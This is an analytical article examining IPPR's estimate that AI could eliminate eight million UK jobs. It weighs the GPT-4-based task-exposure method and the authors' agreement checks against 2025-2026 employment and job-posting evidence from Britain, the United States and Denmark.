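Jung and Srinivasa Desikan did compare GPT-4's judgements with human ones, but they used their own. On a sample of tasks, they agreed with the model 87 per cent of the time for "here and now" AI and 76 per cent for integrated AI. They also reported a correlation of 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match) on a sample of 250 tasks. They said the disagreements were often over borderline cases such as research, analysis and monitoring.

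The 87 per cent agreement on "here and now" AI is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 rarely answered yes. If the authors also considered about 11 per cent of tasks exposed, a model that answered no to everything would have agreed with them 89 per cent of the time. The result is better if their sample contained more exposed tasks, but they do not give the mix. The 76 per cent agreement on integrated AI is clearly better than the 52 per cent or so expected by chance if GPT-4 and the authors each answered yes 59 per cent of the time.

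The correlation reported in the appendix on integrated AI is too high to fit the 76 per cent agreement rate. Two sets of yes-or-no answers that agree 76 per cent of the time cannot have a correlation above about 0.61, so the two figures must come from different samples or different kinds of score.

The effect of the 24 per cent disagreement on the eight million figure depends on its direction, which is unknown. If GPT-4 erred towards yes about as often as towards no, the errors would roughly cancel and exposure would stay near 59 per cent. If GPT-4 had said yes and the authors had said no in every disputed case, exposure by the authors' judgement would be about 35 per cent, and the worst case about 4.7 million jobs. If every dispute went the other way, the worst case would be about 11 million. Neither extreme is likely, but counting the disagreements in each direction would have narrowed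 the range a lot.

Even perfect agreement would only show that GPT-4 had reproduced the authors' opinions. They had used their own principles to adjust how it scored tasks, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. None of the checks involved timing a person doing a task with and without AI.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite one experiment of that kind, in which management consultants using GPT-4 finished tasks 25 per cent faster and produced better work. That is a large benefit, but only half the speed-up IPPR required to count a task as exposed. One experiment with early tools can't settle what integrated AI would do, but it suggests that GPT-4 and the authors could easily have both rated a task as exposed when timing the work would not have supported that rating.

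The British government's AI Security Institute has since piloted a more direct approach, testing tasks based on O*NET with human participants in a controlled setting. It aimed for a representative sample of the UK workforce and intends to use the results to build estimates for the whole economy.

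## Task exposure against the employment evidence, 2025 to 2026

No economist seems to have published a critique that names the eight million figure. The relevant objections are to the task-exposure method in general, mainly that exposure alone does not predict job loss. In March 2024 this objection rested mostly on argument, but researchers have since been able to compare exposure scores with changes in employment after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

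### Why an exposed task need not cost a job

An exposed task leads to job losses only if employers adopt AI for it, customers do not respond to lower prices by buying more, employers can rearrange the remaining tasks into fewer jobs, and no new work fills the time saved. IPPR's full-displacement scenario assumes all four conditions hold. Whether employers can rearrange the tasks depends partly on how many people do the same job. If AI saves 30 per cent of secretaries' time, an office with 100 of them can manage with 70, but an office with one secretary still needs that secretary.

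Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, illustrated the point about demand with a freelance researcher who sells ten pieces of research a year for $10,000 each (Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*). If AI halves the time each piece takes, competition will probably halve the price. If customers then buy more than twice as much research, there is more work for researchers. Economists call customers' responsiveness to price the elasticity of demand.

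A rough calculation shows how sensitive IPPR's result is to the elasticity of demand. The full-displacement scenario implies that AI cuts the labour needed for a given amount of output by 24 per cent. If labour is the only cost, prices fall by the same 24 per cent and the elasticity is ε, employment becomes 0.76^(1−ε) times its former level. When ε is zero, as IPPR assumes, 7.9 million jobs disappear. At 0.5 the loss is about 4.2 million, at 1 there is no loss, and above 1 employment grows. These figures are not forecasts, because elasticity varies across a real economy, and it is a coincidence that the result at 0.5 is near IPPR's central scenario. But Klein Teeselink said that economists know little about which jobs have a high elasticity, and that uncertainty alone could change the estimate from eight million jobs lost to none.

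The effect of AI on a job also depends on which tasks it takes over. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations with many exposed tasks, but pay could rise or fall. When AI does a human resources specialist's paperwork, wages rise because the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it. Wages fall when AI does the difficult parts of a junior software engineer's job, because more people can do the rest. A measure based on the share of exposed tasks, like IPPR's, can give both jobs the same score.

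Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cited two people who argue against alarm. Torsten Bell, then head of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, had pointed to 14 years of failed predictions of imminent technological unemployment. Employers still had many unfilled vacancies, and many people were working longer hours than in the recent past. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues had found that around 60 per cent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940. Autor described AI as a tool, "like a calculator or a chainsaw", that extends people's expertise and does not usually replace it.

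Jung and Srinivasa Desikan replied that this change would probably be faster. Steam engines took about 120 years to spread and electricity about 60, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The comparison is loose, because signing up for a free website is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new power source or an office around AI. They also argued that automation had done lasting harm without causing mass unemployment. They cited an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation explained 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

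Their remaining reply was that displaced people might not find enough similar jobs to move into. Jung later gave Vickers (2025) a reason specific to Britain, in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*. He said that people who quit a job to retrain lose their income and, once their savings run out, rely on benefits that are very low by international standards.

These are good reasons to expect a painful transition, but they do not support the assumptions of flat demand and universal adoption behind the eight million figure.

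### Exposed jobs in Britain

Exposure scores could correctly identify which workers are at risk and still be useless for estimating how many jobs are lost, so it makes sense to test them separately for each purpose. For testing the number of lost jobs, IPPR's scenarios are easier to compare with other results as shares of the 33 million people in work. Job losses in the central and worst cases come to 1.7 and 4.5 per cent for "here and now" AI, and to 13 and 24 per cent for integrated AI.

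The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) concluded that hiring was falling faster in more exposed occupations but that the cause was uncertain. It cited a McKinsey analysis in which job adverts fell by 38 per cent in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025 and by 21 per cent in less exposed ones. If adverts in highly exposed occupations would also have fallen by 21 per cent without AI, more than half of the fall in those occupations had other causes.

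The government also warned that "exposure is not adoption", because most indices measure whether AI could do or assist with a task, not whether firms have used it to cut labour. Exposed occupations may be more sensitive to interest rates, which began to rise before ChatGPT was released. The number of 16 to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024, which looks like an effect of AI. But hospitality, which has relatively low exposure, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

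Klein Teeselink's study of British firms is the closest thing to a test of scores like IPPR's. It uses Eloundou and colleagues' threshold for exposure and averages the scores across each firm's workforce. More and less exposed firms followed similar paths until ChatGPT's release, then gradually diverged. Vickers reported the results, which drew on millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Highly exposed firms cut employment by an average of 4.5 per cent, almost entirely in junior positions, and became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies.

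Exposure did predict which firms would hire less, but mostly in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage ones, more and less exposed firms behaved much the same even after ChatGPT's release. Job adverts for software engineers and data analysts fell most, while those for sales representatives rose slightly. By contrast, IPPR had expected the first wave to affect mainly secretarial and administrative jobs with low or medium pay.

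The King's figure of a 4.5 per cent fall covers only highly exposed firms, so it is not comparable with IPPR's worst case for "here and now" AI, although the percentages match. If, for illustration, those firms employed half of all workers, the loss would be about 740,000 jobs. That is somewhat above IPPR's central estimate for "here and now" AI and about a sixth of its central estimate for integrated AI. It could be too high, since some of the people whom exposed firms did not hire will have found jobs elsewhere.

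Klein Teeselink doubts that the result shows automation, and told Singh that firms may instead be holding back on hiring because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years. The study with Carey offers some support, since postings fell further in countries with stricter employment protection, where hiring someone is a bigger commitment. If uncertainty is the explanation, hiring could recover once firms know more, or fall further if they decide they can do without the staff.

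Some of the decline appears to have reversed already. According to the UK government, Klein Teeselink found that postings returned to their original levels after around 20 months, which would be the summer of 2024 if counted from ChatGPT's release. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reported a similar finding from Bloomberg Economics. Vacancies in exposed roles were falling before ChatGPT, dropped further just after its release, and have risen since the summer of 2024. However, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* estimates that postings in the second quarter of 2025 were still 5.5 per cent lower than earlier hiring patterns would imply.

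Job adverts are only a guide to hiring, and employment figures fit IPPR's scenarios less well. In April 2026 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, compared 412 occupations and found no meaningful difference between more and less exposed ones, according to TechRound. Its economist Pedro Serôdio then repeated the analysis with official survey data up to March 2026. *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* (Serôdio, 2026) reports that employment in the most exposed occupations is 5 to 10 per cent higher than when ChatGPT was released, depending on the measure of exposure, while employment in the least exposed is 2 to 4 per cent lower.

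This does not mean AI created the extra jobs. Exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT, and Serôdio did not conclude that AI had a significant effect in either direction. Employment can also grow while hiring is weak, if fewer people leave their jobs. But if AI had already displaced workers on the scale of IPPR's central scenario for integrated AI, the losses would be very hard to miss.

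Serôdio's figures for the least exposed jobs also raise a problem for IPPR's advice that government should help create such jobs in social care and the green economy, because employers aren't necessarily hiring for jobs that AI can't do. Employment in care has grown, but building trades, machine operation, warehousing and delivery account for almost all of the decline among the least exposed occupations. Serôdio attributes this decline largely to planning rules, energy prices and other costs.

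An effect on employment should be easiest to see in London, where office work is concentrated. The Greater London Authority (2026) found that London was the most exposed region in the country, but cautioned that high exposure does not automatically mean job losses. Baroness Minouche Shafik, one of the prime minister's economic advisers, said in June that fears of widespread unemployment were out of proportion to the evidence and that some technology executives and investors were amplifying them (HRreview, *Labour market yet to show major AI impact on jobs*).

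### Young workers and remote work

The best evidence that exposure matters for some workers comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using scores that Eloundou and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

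Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job displacement. Total employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

The 19 per cent shortfall for that one age group is about as large as the loss in IPPR's central scenario for an occupation just above the 40 per cent cut-off, but IPPR applied that loss to everyone in the occupation. IPPR's exposure scores can't explain the difference between age groups either. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan found that jobs needing less experience were more exposed, by an average of 16 percentage points for each step down O*NET's scale of preparation, but that finding compares kinds of job. A software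 developer aged 24 has the same exposure score as one aged 50.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they looked at how people use AI. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index that matches requests to its model Claude with O*NET tasks and records whether the user hands the task over or works on it with Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly work with the model. This supports the objection that exposure scores combine two opposite effects.

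They describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their sample than in national surveys. Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 from data on more than 800 occupations. According to City AM's *Goldman*, it found that pressure on hiring was strongest for entry-level workers and the effect on the wider labour market was relatively small.

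The most serious challenge to this line of research is that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, put the rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work at 0.77. Remote work could reduce junior hiring by itself, because it makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested the two factors separately, a large increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero.

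Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains after controlling for remote work, and they argue that remote work would not explain why the declines occur where people use AI to automate. They also have data for the first half of 2026, when the gap was still widening and the shift to remote work was several years old. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations in which the AI scores contained random errors, and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to hide a real effect. GPT-4's errors in scoring tasks may not be random, however, so the simulations don't fully rule out a hidden effect. The dispute is still open, and it concerns only the balance between junior and senior workers.

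Researchers can also avoid this problem by studying AI adoption directly. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers' use of AI to official employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found little or no effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI every day, and workplaces that adopted it created and destroyed jobs at the same rate as before. Serôdio cites a study of 21,600 American firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their headcount by about 10 per cent compared with firms that had not adopted it. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may have more money to spend on it, but the result would be surprising if firms were using AI mainly to cut staff.

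The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on one online freelancing platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Other research found that demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. Exposure is likely to be a better guide for freelancers than for employees, because a client can stop buying a single task from a freelancer without reorganising anyone's job.

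### The move to integrated AI

Much of this evidence is about the first of IPPR's two waves. The second wave depends on integrated AI. Agents that can work with a firm's data and software are now ordinary commercial products, built on models much stronger than GPT-4. Jung told Vickers in late 2025 that agentic AI was "only in its infancy" when IPPR wrote the report, so the second wave might arrive sooner than expected. Klein Teeselink, who works with AI for about 80 per cent of the day, now leaves all research coding to agents, checks the results, and may no longer need a research assistant for that work.

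In January 2026 the UK government estimated that the length of task AI agents can complete in fields such as coding doubles about every seven months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its own tasks, which are largely software tasks.

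Adoption is far behind IPPR's scenarios, which assume that AI is in use everywhere it could be. The UK government cited a survey from July 2025 in which only around one in five firms used AI or planned to. The share was 36 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 14 per cent among those with five to nine. The government also said that fewer than a third of employees used AI at the firms that had adopted it. These figures are more than a year old and have probably risen.

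The technical condition for the second wave has largely been met, but the economic one has not. The small effects so far are evidence against the expectation that eight million jobs would be lost by now, but IPPR never gave a date. They are much weaker evidence about what will happen once most firms have connected agents to their systems, which depends on how quickly firms adopt them and whether employers use the time saved to cut staff or to produce more.

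### Later uses of the figure

IPPR has continued to use the number, with varying amounts of context. When the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, IPPR gave both extremes of the estimate. A month later, in *Revealed* (2025), IPPR drew on the same analysis of 22,000 tasks but did not mention the eight million figure. It said that AI could significantly transform or replace up to 70 per cent of tasks in computer-based jobs, although the analysis had assessed only whether AI could help a person do them faster.

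IPPR (2026) repeated the figure in May 2026 in *Overhaul worker rights to prevent AI-driven inequality*, a press release calling for stronger workers' rights. It wrote that up to eight million jobs "could eventually be displaced by AI technologies". "Eventually" is an improvement on the Guardian's earlier timescale of three to five years. But the release omitted both the central scenario and the one with no job losses. It mentioned the better outcome only in general terms, as something that could happen if employers consulted their workers.

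In the same release, IPPR reported a survey in which one in 25 workers said they had already lost a job because of AI. Across the whole workforce, that would be about 1.3 million people, close to the worst case for "here and now" AI. Official employment data show no loss of that size in exposed occupations, though many of those people may have found other work, and people who lose a job do not always know why.

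Darren Jones, a Labour MP, gave a lecture on 30 November 2026 that IPPR's own journal published in abridged form as *A modern Britain*. Jones (2026) cited the Windfall Trust's estimate that AI agents could affect between one and seven million British workers. He put the possible cost to the public finances at up to £50 billion in lost tax and £20 billion in extra welfare spending. The top of the Windfall Trust's range is not far below IPPR's worst case, but Jones also gave the bottom of the range and said the outcome would depend on the pace of adoption.
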